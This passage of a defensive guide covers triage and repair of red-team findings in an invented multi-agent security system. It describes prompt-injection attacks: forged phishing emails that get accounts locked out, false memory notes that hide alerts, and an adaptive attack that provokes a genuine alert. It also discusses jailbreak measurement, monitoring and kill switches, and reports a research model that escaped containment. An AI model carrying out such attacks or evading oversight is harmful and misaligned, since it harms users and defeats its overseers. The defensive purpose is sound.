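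Sorting avoids the AIVSS formula's mistake of adding up ordinal ratings, but it has little in common with SSVC because it has no branch for exploitation or exposure. It also adds almost nothing for a red team's findings. A successful attack has usually shown that the factor is present, so CVSS severity alone decides the order. Because status comes first, a trivial flaw linked to a confirmed factor ranks above a critical one whose factor is still uncertain. In the invented system, F4 could rank above a critical flaw on an untested link.

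### How a chain changes the order

Chaining F2 and F1 is worse than either finding alone. The false note (F2) gets the alert about the lockout (F1) closed, so no administrator is prompted to restore the account, as one would be with F1 alone. Without the lockout, F2 has no attack to hide.

The chain is also more likely to work than it looks. With one email for each step, its chance of success is 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%. With ten emails for each step, the steps have an 80% and a 97% chance of success, so the chain has about a 78% chance, assuming that attempts are independent and nobody notices the failed ones. An owner who multiplied the single-attempt rates would dismiss a chain that a patient attacker could usually complete.

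Security teams sometimes warn that two medium findings can combine into a critical one. Suppose a different system requires an analyst to approve every lockout, but the response agent goes ahead with it if nobody answers within an hour. One weakness lets an outsider put a false request in the approval queue, where an analyst would reject it. Another lets an outsider send one case to the wrong analyst, which staff would notice and correct by the next day. Each is Medium by the invented company's descriptions. Together they are Critical, because an outsider can send a false request to the wrong analyst and the agent will lock someone out if the request sits unread for an hour.

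The claim holds in that case because the second weakness removes the reason for rating the first one Medium. It doesn't hold for every pair of weaknesses. For example, two different ways of misdirecting a case would still be Medium. CISA describes the same mechanism in ordinary software, where one flaw lets an attacker run code only from inside the network and another leaks information that helps the attacker get inside. CISA lets analysts consider the second flaw when deciding whether the first is automatable.

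A team can search for such pairs systematically because its severity table already lists what would change each finding's rating. For each finding, the team checks whether any other finding would cause that change. Four findings need only 12 checks, but 40 need 1,560, so a team with a long list should start with the findings that an outsider can reach.

The team lists the findings in each chain and counts how many chains each finding appears in, to find the repair that breaks the most chains. The invented system has two chains.

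| Chain | Result |
|---|---|
| F2 + F1 | A lockout whose alert the orchestrator closes |
| F2 + F3 | Someone with a stolen credential reads other customers' logs, and a false note explains away the alert |

F2 appears in both chains, so repairing it breaks both. The team then crosses out the broken chains and counts again until no chains are left. When many chains overlap, this procedure can lead to more repairs than necessary, because the finding that breaks the most chains at first may not belong to the smallest set of repairs that breaks them all. For a dozen findings, a short program can try all 4,096 possible sets instead.

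But the team can't set the order by the count alone, because a stranger can still lock people out with F1 after F2 is fixed. The team has also inferred both chains from separate results, so it should run each chain from start to finish before the owner spends much money breaking it.

### Deadlines that assume a patch

In June 2026 CISA issued binding directive BOD 26-04, which replaces two older directives and requires federal civilian agencies to meet new repair deadlines from December 7, 2026. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out the 16 possible combinations of answers to four yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and whether they gain total control. If all four answers are yes, the agency has three days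 to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Other combinations allow 14 days, 60 days or a wait until the next major upgrade.

The directive works well for flaws in published products. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported that in October 2026 agencies had only days to install patches for critical flaws in the programming language PHP, which hackers were exploiting. The patches already existed. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that the three-day deadline assumes an available patch or mitigation, and that the guidance does not cover flaws without a patch. The owner of the invented system cannot download a patch for F1, because its own engineers have to design one.

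FedRAMP's rules suit agents better. They become mandatory for cloud providers on the same date, with a grace period until March 7, 2027. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) covers weaknesses of every kind, not only those with a public identifier. Its deadlines depend on the impact on government customers, whether exploitation is likely and whether the weakness is reachable from the internet. A provider can meet them by reducing the impact to a lower level, even if the weakness remains. The deadlines are less strict than they appear because the rules say providers "should" meet them. Providers should still finish repairing flaws in CISA's catalogue by CISA's date, even after fully mitigating them.

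The two sets of rules also differ on what counts as exposed. CISA's definition covers machines that outsiders can access over a public network, and the response agent may not be one. FedRAMP counts any component that might process harmful data from the internet, however deep in the system it sits. This definition covers F1, where the outsider's text passes through two other agents before it does damage.

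The invented company has to follow these two sets of rules only if it serves the US government, but it can still use them for comparison. The table assumes partial control for CISA's rules. For FedRAMP, it assumes Class C, the second-strictest of four classes, and the second-highest impact level, which includes disruption at more than one agency.

| Finding | CISA | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|
| F1 and F2 | 14 days, or 60 if email does not count as public exposure | 4 days |
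| F3 | Next major upgrade | 8 days, or 64 if exploitation is unlikely |

CISA's long deadline for F3 is hard to defend in a company that holds several customers' logs and can make the repair in a day. *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, notes that CISA's deadlines change with the facts, so taking a machine off the internet can extend the deadline. The facts can also shorten it, and F3's long deadline no longer makes sense if text planted in a log turns out to steer the investigator.

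### The order for the four findings

| Place | Finding | Main reason | Deadline for the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F1 | Critical without any help from another weakness | 14 days |
| 2 | F2 | Open to anyone with an email address, and part of both chains | 28 days |
| 3 | F3 | Needs a stolen credential, and is part of one chain | 3 days |
| 4 | F4 | Gives the attacker no power | Next rewrite of the instructions |

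F3 ranks third but has the earliest deadline of the four findings. The ranking sets the order in which findings get the engineers responsible for the orchestrator and the response agent, and F3 doesn't need them. The person who manages credentials can fix F3 while those engineers work on F1. If the company had only one engineer for everything, F3 would probably go first, since it would delay F1 by just a day.

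The company keeps F1 first until its repair no longer depends on anyone's judgement, and starts on F2 as soon as the same engineers are free. F2 could arguably come first, because the company can restrict the response agent on the first day, for example by requiring an analyst to approve lockouts, and CERT/CC accepts that a working mitigation can lower a flaw's priority. But an analyst who checks the case memory before approving a lockout may find a false note planted through F2.

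## Containing, fixing and retesting critical and high findings

The company can contain F1 on the day the report arrives, long before its engineers have designed a repair. Containment is a quick restriction that limits the harm but leaves the cause in place, so the company has to track its progress on each finding. It takes each finding through seven steps and keeps evidence from every step, because someone who wasn't involved will later have to decide whether to trust the result.

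| Step | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|
| Confirm that the attack works on the live version | The trace of a successful run, with the versions of all four agents |
| Contain the harm | The changed setting, the time, and a run of the attack that the restriction stopped |
| Search the logs for earlier use | The queries, the period they cover, and an explanation for each hit |
| Find the cause | An experiment in which changing one part made the attack fail |
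| Fix the cause | The change, its reviewer, and the date it reached every copy of the system |
| Retest | Traces of all attempts, and the tester's name |
| Close | The final status, who decided on it, and what would reopen the finding |

Confirming a finding usually takes more than one try. To have a 95% chance of at least one success with F1's email, an engineer needs 9 attempts if the true rate is 30%, and 14 if it is 20%, the low end of the interval. F2, which worked in 15% of attempts, needs 19. A program can run these attempts against a copy of the live system, but for a Critical finding the company shouldn't wait for the results. The red team's trace is enough to justify restricting the response agent for an afternoon, because the restriction is easy to lift if it proves unnecessary.

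### Ways to contain an agent

| Measure | In the invented system | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Require approval | An analyst approves every account action before the response agent carries it out | Minutes of delay by day, more at night |
| Withdraw a tool | The response agent loses the command that disables accounts | A thief keeps a stolen account until a person shuts it off |
| Cut a link | Reported emails go to analysts instead of the intake agent | Analysts have to sort every reported email themselves |
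| Clear the memory | The company empties the case memory or restores an old copy | Genuine notes disappear along with false ones |
| Stop the system | All four agents stop | Customers lose alert sorting and fast response |

AIVSS advises restricting an agent before patching when a finding's score comes mainly from the agent factors. F1's score doesn't, but the advice still suits F1 because the email does harm only through the response agent's power to disable accounts.

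The company chooses to fix F1 by requiring an analyst's approval, and whether that works depends on what the analyst sees. An analyst who reads only the orchestrator's task sees the same claim that misled the agents, that the director's account is compromised and needs disabling, without seeing that it came from an outsider. The approval screen should show the original email and state that the request began with an outsider's text. It should leave out notes from the case memory, because F2 lets an outsider plant false ones there.

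*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) warns that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. If an analyst wrongly approves one forged request in ten, F1's success rate falls from 30% to 3% per email, but an attacker who sends ten independent emails still has a 26% chance of locking someone out. That risk may be tolerable for the two weeks until the repair is due, but analyst approval would be a poor permanent defence.

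Requiring approval only for account actions also leaves a gap. The red team only disabled accounts, but the response agent can isolate machines too, and nobody checks the origin of those tasks either. The company therefore requires approval to isolate a machine if the case began with a reported email. Isolation stays automatic in cases that began with an alert, because malware can spread while an analyst reviews the request. This is risky, since the only evidence that attacks using text planted in alerts and logs don't work is that ten attempts failed.

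For F2, the company takes away the orchestrator's permission to write to the memory and has an analyst review the existing notes. Emptying the memory would remove the false notes already there but would not stop new ones being added. If the company did want to empty the memory, it would need to copy it first, because the false notes are the evidence that someone has used the weakness.

### Switching off a system that defends others

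Stopping all four agents would expose customers, even though it would end all four findings at once and would be the cautious choice for many kinds of software. Suppose thieves take over four customer accounts in a typical week, two by day and two by night, and the response agent normally disables each within a minute. If an analyst has to approve each action, disabling an account takes 15 minutes by day and an hour by night, which gives thieves about two and a half extra hours of access a week. With all four agents stopped, analysts have to find the stolen accounts among unsorted alerts. If that takes a day per account, thieves get a total of 96 hours of access a week.

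A full stop would have to prevent a great deal of additional harm to justify that difference, and approval already blocks most forged lockouts. The case for a full stop is stronger if an attacker is using the system and nobody knows which agents are affected, or if the agents are doing damage faster than people can undo it. Even then, the company can stop the response agent first and let the others continue to sort alerts, provided analysts check the cases that the orchestrator closes. OWASP also describes limiting an agent system's features as an option between continuing to use it and discontinuing it.

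Attackers might also try to trigger the shutdown. If the system stopped automatically whenever the intake agent saw a suspicious instruction, anyone could switch off a customer's defences by email before breaking in. An automatic stop should therefore respond to what the agents do, such as disabling ten accounts in a minute, and hand the agents' work to people when it takes effect.

### How a stop works and how long it takes

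Stopping an agent must not depend on the agent obeying a command. OWASP gives the hypothetical case of a trading agent that ignores software commands to shut down and keeps making unauthorised trades until staff disconnect the network by hand. OWASP recommends putting controls in the underlying infrastructure, where a hijacked agent cannot override them.

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes one example, a central system that tracks the company's research workloads, including agents that run during training and evaluation. The system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model under training and, if they find a serious enough problem, send the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests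 model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache (a temporary store of recent answers) in that permission check, and OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay.

An agent cannot take further steps after this kind of stop, because each one needs the model. But in the 35 seconds before the stop takes effect, a response agent that disables an account every two seconds could lock out 17 more people. Refusing further model output also doesn't recall commands that other programs have already received, so the invented company should revoke the response agent's credential at the same moment and keep a list of the agent's recent actions to reverse.

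Control Room also refuses all requests if it fails or if someone tampers with it. That is sensible for research, where the main loss is time. In a system that protects customers, the same design would let an attacker disable the defence by crashing the stop mechanism. The invented company would do better with a system that removes the response agent's powers and sends incoming alerts straight to analysts when the mechanism fails.

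The 35 seconds start only after the decision to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes a September incident in which the other delays were far longer. An OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

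An owner should therefore rehearse stopping the system. In the invented company, someone triggers the stop without warning on a test copy while the response agent is working through a list of tasks, then measures the time until the last command appears in the log. The rehearsal should also cover nights and weekends, when the person with the authority to stop the system may be asleep.

### Searching for earlier attacks

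Someone may have used a weakness before the red team found it, so staff check past activity for each finding. For F1, they list every account the response agent has disabled and trace each lockout to the material that started the case. A lockout is suspicious if a reported email was the only evidence against the account. For F2, they look for memory notes that repeat claims from outside, then reopen the alerts that the orchestrator closed because of those notes. For F3, they look for queries that used the investigator's credential to open one customer's logs during another customer's case, and for any use of the credential from an unfamiliar machine.

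The search depends on what the system has logged. OWASP says investigators need to know when each tool was used, by which agent, with what parameters and for what purpose. The invented company also needs the original emails. If it has kept only the intake agent's summaries, staff will see a recommendation to disable an account but can't tell whether it began with an attacker. In that case, the record should state that the company doesn't know whether anyone exploited F1, and give the period for which evidence is missing.

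A sample can miss attacks as well. Suppose the response agent has disabled 900 accounts, and staff check 300 of them at random and find nothing wrong. If seven of the 900 lockouts were forged, the chance that the sample missed all seven would be about (2/3)^7, or nearly 6%, so the clean result doesn't rule out seven victims. For a Critical finding, it is better to check every case that began with a reported email.

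### Testing the cause before building the fix

The red team's report gives a cause for each finding, but the engineers should test it before they spend two weeks on a repair. The traces make this fairly easy. For F1, an engineer takes the 18 successful attempts, deletes the recommendation from each of the intake agent's summaries and reruns the rest of the system several times per case. If the lockouts stop, the outsider's claim was causing them through the summary. If some continue, the claim is also reaching later agents another way, perhaps through the case memory, and repairing only the summaries would not prevent every lockout.

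### What each kind of fix guarantees

The response agent's software could refuse to disable any account on a protected list, such as the finance director's. No email could then get that account disabled, whatever the models do. A filter that recognises most forged notes would be a weaker fix, because some emails would still work.

| Kind of fix | What the owner can rely on | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
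| Limit permissions | The agent cannot take the forbidden action | A wrong setting, or another credential with the same power |
| Limit the flow of data | An outsider's words cannot reach the agent that acts | A new link, or a field that accepts free text |
| Require approval | A person can stop the action | Haste, or a misleading screen |
| Filter inputs or outputs | Fewer attacks get through | An attack the filter doesn't recognise |
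| Retrain or instruct the model | The model follows planted text less often | An attack unlike those in training |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain that many filters are themselves AI models, so the attacker has to deceive two models instead of one, which is harder but not impossible. A filter that misses one in ten of F1's forged notes cuts the success rate to 3%, the same as the analyst who wrongly approves one in ten. At that rate, an attacker who can send 100 independent emails still has a 95% chance of at least one success. Retraining has improved considerably since 2025, but persistent attackers still broke up to four of 40 vulnerable tasks after PIPETTE's retraining.

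These measures are still worth having because they reduce the number of attacks that reach the stronger controls and are often quick to install. But they aren't enough for an owner to record a Critical finding as fixed.

### Six designs and what they give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues want it to be impossible for untrusted text to trigger a consequential action once an agent has read it. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can guarantee this, but they describe six ways to build a narrower agent that can, if its owner accepts that it will do less.

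| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Get a permitted action chosen through a misleading request | Requests that nobody foresaw |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change what goes into an action, such as the body of an email | Changing course after a surprising result |
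| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document separately and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Distort the answer about the attacker's own document | Questions that don't split up this way |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never reads outside text; another reads it but has no tools | Tamper with text that the first model passes on unread | Tasks in which the next step depends on what the text says |
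| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models | Change the content that the program handles | Steps that the program didn't provide for |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion | Answers that take account of the user's wording |

In the dual LLM design, the model with tools works with labels instead of untrusted text. If it needs an email address from an untrusted document, it uses a second model without tools to find the address and store it under a name such as VAR. The first model can then request an email to VAR without reading the address, which ordinary software fills in when it sends the message. Instructions in the document cannot reach the model with tools, but the document can still supply the wrong address.

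The CaMeL framework (Debenedetti et al., 2025) takes this further by having the model write a program. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. Before the model sees the calendar, it writes a three-line program that reads today's entries, has a model without tools format them, and emails the result to the boss's address. Text planted in a calendar entry can change what the email contains, but it can't change the recipient or add a fourth step because the program is already written.

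A fixed plan would work for the response agent, whose tasks follow a few set patterns. It is much harder to use for the investigator, because each query depends on what the last one returned. An investigation usually starts with one odd login, which leads to an address and then to another machine. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar limitation for an agent that answers questions from a database. If the agent never sees the results of its queries, it cannot judge whether they answer the question. A fixed plan would make the investigator safer but much worse at investigating. It seems better to let it read freely and restrict the actions it can trigger.

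### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker check. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of these three things within a session: process untrustworthy text, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

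Each of Meta's example agents is restricted in a different way. A travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, so it asks before it books or pays for anything. A research assistant reads the web and fills in forms, so it works without the user's data. A coding agent changes internal systems at high speed, so it reads only material whose authors the company trusts. An agent's restrictions can also change during a session. For example, it can research on the internet first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

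An owner who checks the invented system one agent at a time would find nothing wrong.

| Agent | Untrustworthy text | Sensitive systems or data | Changes or outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Investigator | Yes, in the logs | Yes | No |
| Orchestrator | Only through reports and memory | Yes | Yes |
| Response agent | Only through tasks | Yes | Yes |

No agent has a plain "yes" in all three columns, yet the attack in F1 works. The orchestrator and the response agent do process an outsider's text, because the intake agent paraphrases it and passes it on. Meta's advice to look for a path that connects all three properties is therefore more useful here than counting the properties of each agent. To find such a path in a multi-agent system, the owner has to follow the text across every link between agents.

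Meta also warns that the rule is no substitute for other precautions. Users may confirm a warning without reading it, and the rule doesn't address excessive privileges or less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. An attack on a security system can consist entirely of misinformation, as F2 does.

### F3: a narrower credential

The engineer fixes F3 without any of these designs, by replacing the investigator's credential with one that the log store issues for each case. The new credential gives access to one customer's logs and expires when the case ends. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't settle which actions the agent has authority to take or on whose behalf. OWASP (2025) lists leaked credentials that let agents act far beyond their intended scope among the top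 ten risks for agents.

Ordinary software has to choose the customer from the case number. If the investigator or the orchestrator could ask for a credential by naming a customer, planted text could get them to name the wrong one. The engineer must also revoke the old credential, because otherwise anyone who stole a copy could keep using it.

To retest F3, a program tries each of the eight customers' credentials on the other seven customers' logs, which makes 56 combinations. One attempt at each is enough because the log store always responds to the same request in the same way. The tester then tries the old credential again, and F3 is fixed if the store refuses every attempt.

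After the repair, the investigator can no longer see that an address attacking one customer also appeared in another customer's logs last week. The company can restore part of this ability with a shared list of attackers' addresses that contains no customer data. A stolen credential will still give access to one customer's logs until the case closes.

### F2: memory with a source and an expiry date

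The fix for F2 adds a source and an expiry date to every note in the case memory. The software that stores the note fills in both. If the orchestrator filled in the source, a malicious email could cause it to record an analyst as the source.

The software has to act on a note's source as well as record it. Ye and colleagues found that models don't reliably keep track of who wrote a text, so an orchestrator that reads "source: reported email" above a note may still treat the note as true. When the orchestrator is deciding whether to close an alert, the software gives it only the notes that analysts wrote or approved. The orchestrator can use the rest for other work, such as grouping similar phishing emails, but if it has read any of them in a case, the software sends that case to an analyst for closing.

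If the orchestrator combines an analyst's comment with a claim from an email, it should label the new note with the less trusted source. Otherwise an attacker could get a false claim accepted by having the orchestrator summarise it alongside a true one. Old notes without a source should count as outside text until an analyst has reviewed them.

The expiry date limits how long a mistake lasts. On its own it would be a weak defence, because an attacker whose note expires after 30 days can plant another, and sending ten emails gives an 80% chance of success. It mainly helps with notes that were true when an analyst wrote them. "This server is under maintenance" is harmless in the week of the maintenance, but a month later it could hide an intrusion. Expiry dates also mean that analysts see more alerts and have to renew the notes that still apply.

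### F1: structured fields instead of summaries

The repair for F1 lets only structured fields pass from the intake agent to the response agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose the same restriction for a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms before another step uses them. A summary with no open-ended text cannot carry a prompt injection, and the chatbot stays useful as long as symptoms fit the fixed format.

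| Field | Allowed values | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | A number | Software |
| Type of case | Phishing, malware, stolen account, other | Intake agent |
| Urgency | Low, medium, high | Intake agent |
| Account concerned | The account named in a security alert, or blank | Software |

The orchestrator receives the same fields and no free text, because it could copy that text into the tasks it writes. The full summary goes only to the analysts' screens. Software in front of the response agent rejects any record with values that aren't allowed, and holds any task that doesn't come from a valid record until an analyst approves it.

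An attacker can still trick the intake agent into choosing the wrong type or urgency. But an email cannot name an account, since only a security alert can fill that field. (Someone might still provoke a real alert about the director's account, and a test with new attacks would have to try that.)

Each additional field can reopen the weakness. An engineer might want to add the name of the employee who reported the email and a box for "entered a password on the fake page", so that the response agent can lock the employee's account before a thief uses it. If the finance director then reported an attacker's email whose text persuaded the intake agent to tick the box, the response agent would lock the director's account. Short text fields are risky too. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest passing on names of at most 30 characters, and say an injection is unlikely to survive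 that limit. That may be good enough for a coding agent, but it gives weaker assurance than a fixed list of values.

The company loses some flexibility. If an employee comments that a colleague's account seems to be sending the phishing emails, the system no longer locks the account automatically. An analyst has to read the comment and decide whether to lock the account. Tasks that begin with the investigator's reports also still wait for approval, because those reports contain free text and nobody has tested whether planted log entries can influence them.

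### The retest

Someone other than the engineer who built the fix should do the retest, because the engineer knows which attacks the fix is meant to stop and will naturally try those. The invented company asks one of the red team's testers, who repeats F1's original attacks the same number of times as in the first test. None of the 60 attempts succeeds.

Before the tester starts, the test copy has to approve every request automatically. If analysts were still approving account actions, 60 failed attempts might only show that the analysts were alert. The tester also runs some genuine account takeovers through the system, because a response agent that refused every task would get the same 0 of 60.

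If the repair had changed nothing and the attempts were independent, the probability of 60 failures in a row would be 0.7^60, about one in two billion, so the repair clearly affected these attacks. The count alone is still consistent with a success rate of up to 5%, but the traces also show that in all 60 attempts the software let only the permitted fields through and none of the email's wording reached the response agent.

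Sixty attempts would prove very little about whether a rarer weakness has been fixed. If an attack works once in 200 attempts on average, there is a 74% chance that all 60 will fail even if the fix did nothing. The tester would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once if the fix did not work.

### Regression tests

A later change can bring back an old weakness, such as a new field in the intake record or a new model that may need different software around it. A regression test is a stored test that runs automatically after such changes to check that an earlier repair still works.

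F1 needs two tests. The first sends the response agent's software a record containing free text and checks that the software refuses it. This test uses no language model, takes less than a second and gives the same result every time, so it can run after every change. The second sends the original emails through the whole system. Because the models' behaviour varies, one failed attack per night would be weak evidence that the fix still works, so the company runs ten. If F1 came back at its old rate of 30%, the second test would have a 97% chance of detecting it on the first night. If it came back at 5%, the chance would be 40% on the first night and 97% within a week.

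A system can pass these tests and still be vulnerable, because the tests contain only known attacks. If developers use the same emails to retrain a model, it may learn to recognise those emails and little else, so the company keeps the test emails out of its training data. TechSpot reported that after the September incident, OpenAI planned to validate its fixes and carry out further adversarial testing before resuming work. The invented company similarly plans a round of new attacks after the repairs.

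### Closing a finding

Engineers often close a record because the attack has stopped working, but that can happen for several reasons. The company uses three statuses to distinguish those reasons.

| Status | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A change has removed the cause, and an independent retest supports this | The record closes, and the regression tests stay |
| Mitigated | The attack works less often or does less harm, but the cause remains | The record stays open, with a named owner and a date |
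| Not reproduced | The attack failed when someone repeated it, and nobody knows why | The record and the containment stay while someone looks for the reason |

F1 was mitigated from the day analysts began approving account actions. If the model's supplier had released an update and the emails had stopped working without any repair, F1 would have been "not reproduced". That status is the most likely to mislead because it looks like good news. The update might have changed how the intake agent words its summaries, and a slightly different email might work as well as before.

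The engineer who made the repair can propose a status, but someone else reads the traces and decides. For F1, that person accepts "fixed" for reported emails and opens a separate record for the untested route through the investigator. F1's record also lists the changes that would reopen it: a new field, a field that accepts free text, or a new link to the response agent.

The company lifts the restriction only after that, and in stages. For the first week, the response agent acts on structured records without approval, and an analyst reviews each lockout within an hour. Every other task still needs approval. The company also reruns the chain of F2 and F1 from start to finish, because closing F1 should have broken it but nobody has checked yet.

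## Comparing security before and after hardening

Before the repair, F1's emails got an account disabled in 18 of 60 attempts. After it, the same emails failed in all 60. This retest supports only the claim that these particular emails no longer work. The company would like to tell its customers something broader, that hardening (all the changes that make attacks succeed less often or do less harm) has made the system safer. That claim depends on six premises, and a careless comparison can make any of them false.

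| Premise | A comparison of F1 that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The attacker is equally capable | Testers write new emails for the first round, and a program replays the same emails in the second |
| The attacker has the same goal | The team tries to lock out the finance director in the first round and a guest account in the second |
| The attacker makes the same effort | The team allows ten emails per victim in the first round and one in the second |
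| Success means the same thing | The team first counts every order to disable an account, then only the orders that an analyst lets through |
| The judge is equally accurate | A model judges both rounds, but misreads the hardened agents' wording more often |
| The difference is larger than chance | The count falls from 3 of 10 to 1 of 10 |

Unequal effort is easy to overlook when the success rates before and after the repair are for different numbers of emails. Suppose the repair cuts one email's chance of locking someone out from 30% to 5%. For an attacker who sends ten emails, the chance falls from 97% to 40%. If the company reported a fall from 97% to 5%, both numbers would be correct, but it would be comparing ten emails before the repair with one after it.

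### What a success rate has to measure

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities the two rates estimate must be worth comparing. As an analogy, they point out that nobody would judge a new medical treatment by comparing the two-year survival of patients who received it with the three-year survival of patients who didn't. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must measure the quantity it stands for. A larger sample can't make up for failing either condition, because a confidence interval accounts only for chance.

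Their main example is a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. The target, Meta's Llama 2, dates from 2023, but the comparison still shows the measurement error clearly. One method had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. To test the first, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the researchers counted the attack as successful if that response was harmful. For the second method, they generated one response per request. If a model gives a harmful answer just 1% of the time, the chance of at least one in 392 responses is 98%. Much of the gap between the two methods could therefore come from the number of tries.

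Chouldechova and colleagues checked this by drawing 49 responses under every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed at around 20%, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words), but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries kept rising with temperature. The successes had spread across more requests, which the average doesn't show. For example, if one request succeeds 40% of the time and another never does, the average is 20%, and 49 tries at each will almost certainly produce a success for only one of them. If both succeed 20% of the time, the average is the same, but 49 tries at each will almost certainly produce a success for both.

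They also took 160 plain requests from another study, without a jailbreak, and drew 50 responses to each from the smallest Llama 2 model. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The other study had reported 31% for the same model and requests, with one response each. The two studies used different judges, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a dishonest vendor could have presented a fall from 83% to 31% without changing the model, by drawing fewer responses in the second test. The best of the 17 jailbreaking methods in the other study reached 88% in about 50 tries. Repeating a plain request may therefore work nearly as well as a clever attack, so a red team should repeat its simplest attack as often as its most elaborate one, both before and after hardening.

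A test can also contain the wrong goals. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that the study had classed as forbidden political activity and found that answering only one of them would clearly violate the developer's policy. The equivalent for F1 would be a test case in which a thief really has taken over the account. Disabling the account would then be the right response, but a repair that stopped the agent from doing so would look like an improvement in security.

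### How judge errors distort the difference

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly marks as successes. If the true attack success rate is a, the rate that the team can expect to see is:

expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

If a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, a true attack success rate of 30% is measured as 34% (0.27 + 0.07), and a true rate of 5% is measured as 14% (0.045 + 0.095). Hardening that cuts the true rate to a sixth therefore appears to cut it only to about two fifths. Even if no attacks succeeded, the measured rate would be 10%.

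A team that knows the judge's error rates can estimate the true attack success rate as a = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). With an observed rate of 14%, an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 90%, that gives 0.04 / 0.8, or 5%. To estimate the error rates, people have to check a sample of the judge's decisions, including some attacks it marked as failures. The correction becomes unreliable when the observed rate is close to the FPR, and can even give a negative answer. The two rates are likely to be close after a good repair, because most of the remaining "successes" are then the judge's mistakes.

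The correction also requires separate error rates for each version of the system. Suppose a change leaves F1's true rate at 30% but makes the agents write longer and more cautious reports, and the judge's TPR falls from 0.9 to 0.6 because it mistakes the cautious tone for a refusal. The observed rate drops from 34% to 25% although the attack works as well as before. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not necessarily reveal this. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The judge's mistakes on one system are more often false alarms, so that system's expected observed rate is 60%, compared with 46% for the other. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe style of answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

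Using several judges can reduce scoring errors. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares three Claude models, using the same five judge models for each, and counts an attack as successful only if at least four judges agree. If each judge had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% and made its mistakes independently, this rule would cut the FPR to about 0.05% and raise the TPR to 92%. Language models tend to misread the same texts, though, so the real gain is probably smaller. The panel also reviewed only attacks that a first judge had marked as successful, so it could remove false positives but not recover attacks the first judge had missed.

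F1 needs no panel, because a program can check the command log for whether the response agent ordered the account disabled. F2 is harder to judge. The orchestrator may have a good reason to close an alert even when the memory contains a false note, so someone has to work out whether the note caused it to close the alert.

### The second round for F1

For the second round, the company gives a red-team tester the design of the repair and three working days to defeat it, the same time the team spent on F1 in the first round. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs or revises with the current defence in mind.

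The intake agent can now pass on only a case type and an urgency, and the software takes the account name from a security alert. The tester therefore enters wrong passwords for a test account that stands in for the finance director's until the system raises a genuine alert. Then the tester sends an email written to make the intake agent label the case as a stolen account. If the system files the email and the alert under the same case, the record is valid and the response agent may act on it. After settling on this method, the tester makes 60 new attempts, each with a different email. The response agent issues the order in three of them.

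In both rounds, the team counts an attack as successful if it results in the order being given, whether or not the order takes effect. Every order in the first round took effect, so the earlier count of 18 does not change.

Three successes in 60 attempts is a rate of 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 14%. The rate in the first round was 30%, so it has fallen by 25 percentage points. The team squares the standard errors of the two rates, adds them and takes the square root to get the standard error of the difference, which is 6.6 points. This gives a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 38 points for the fall. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a difference that large.

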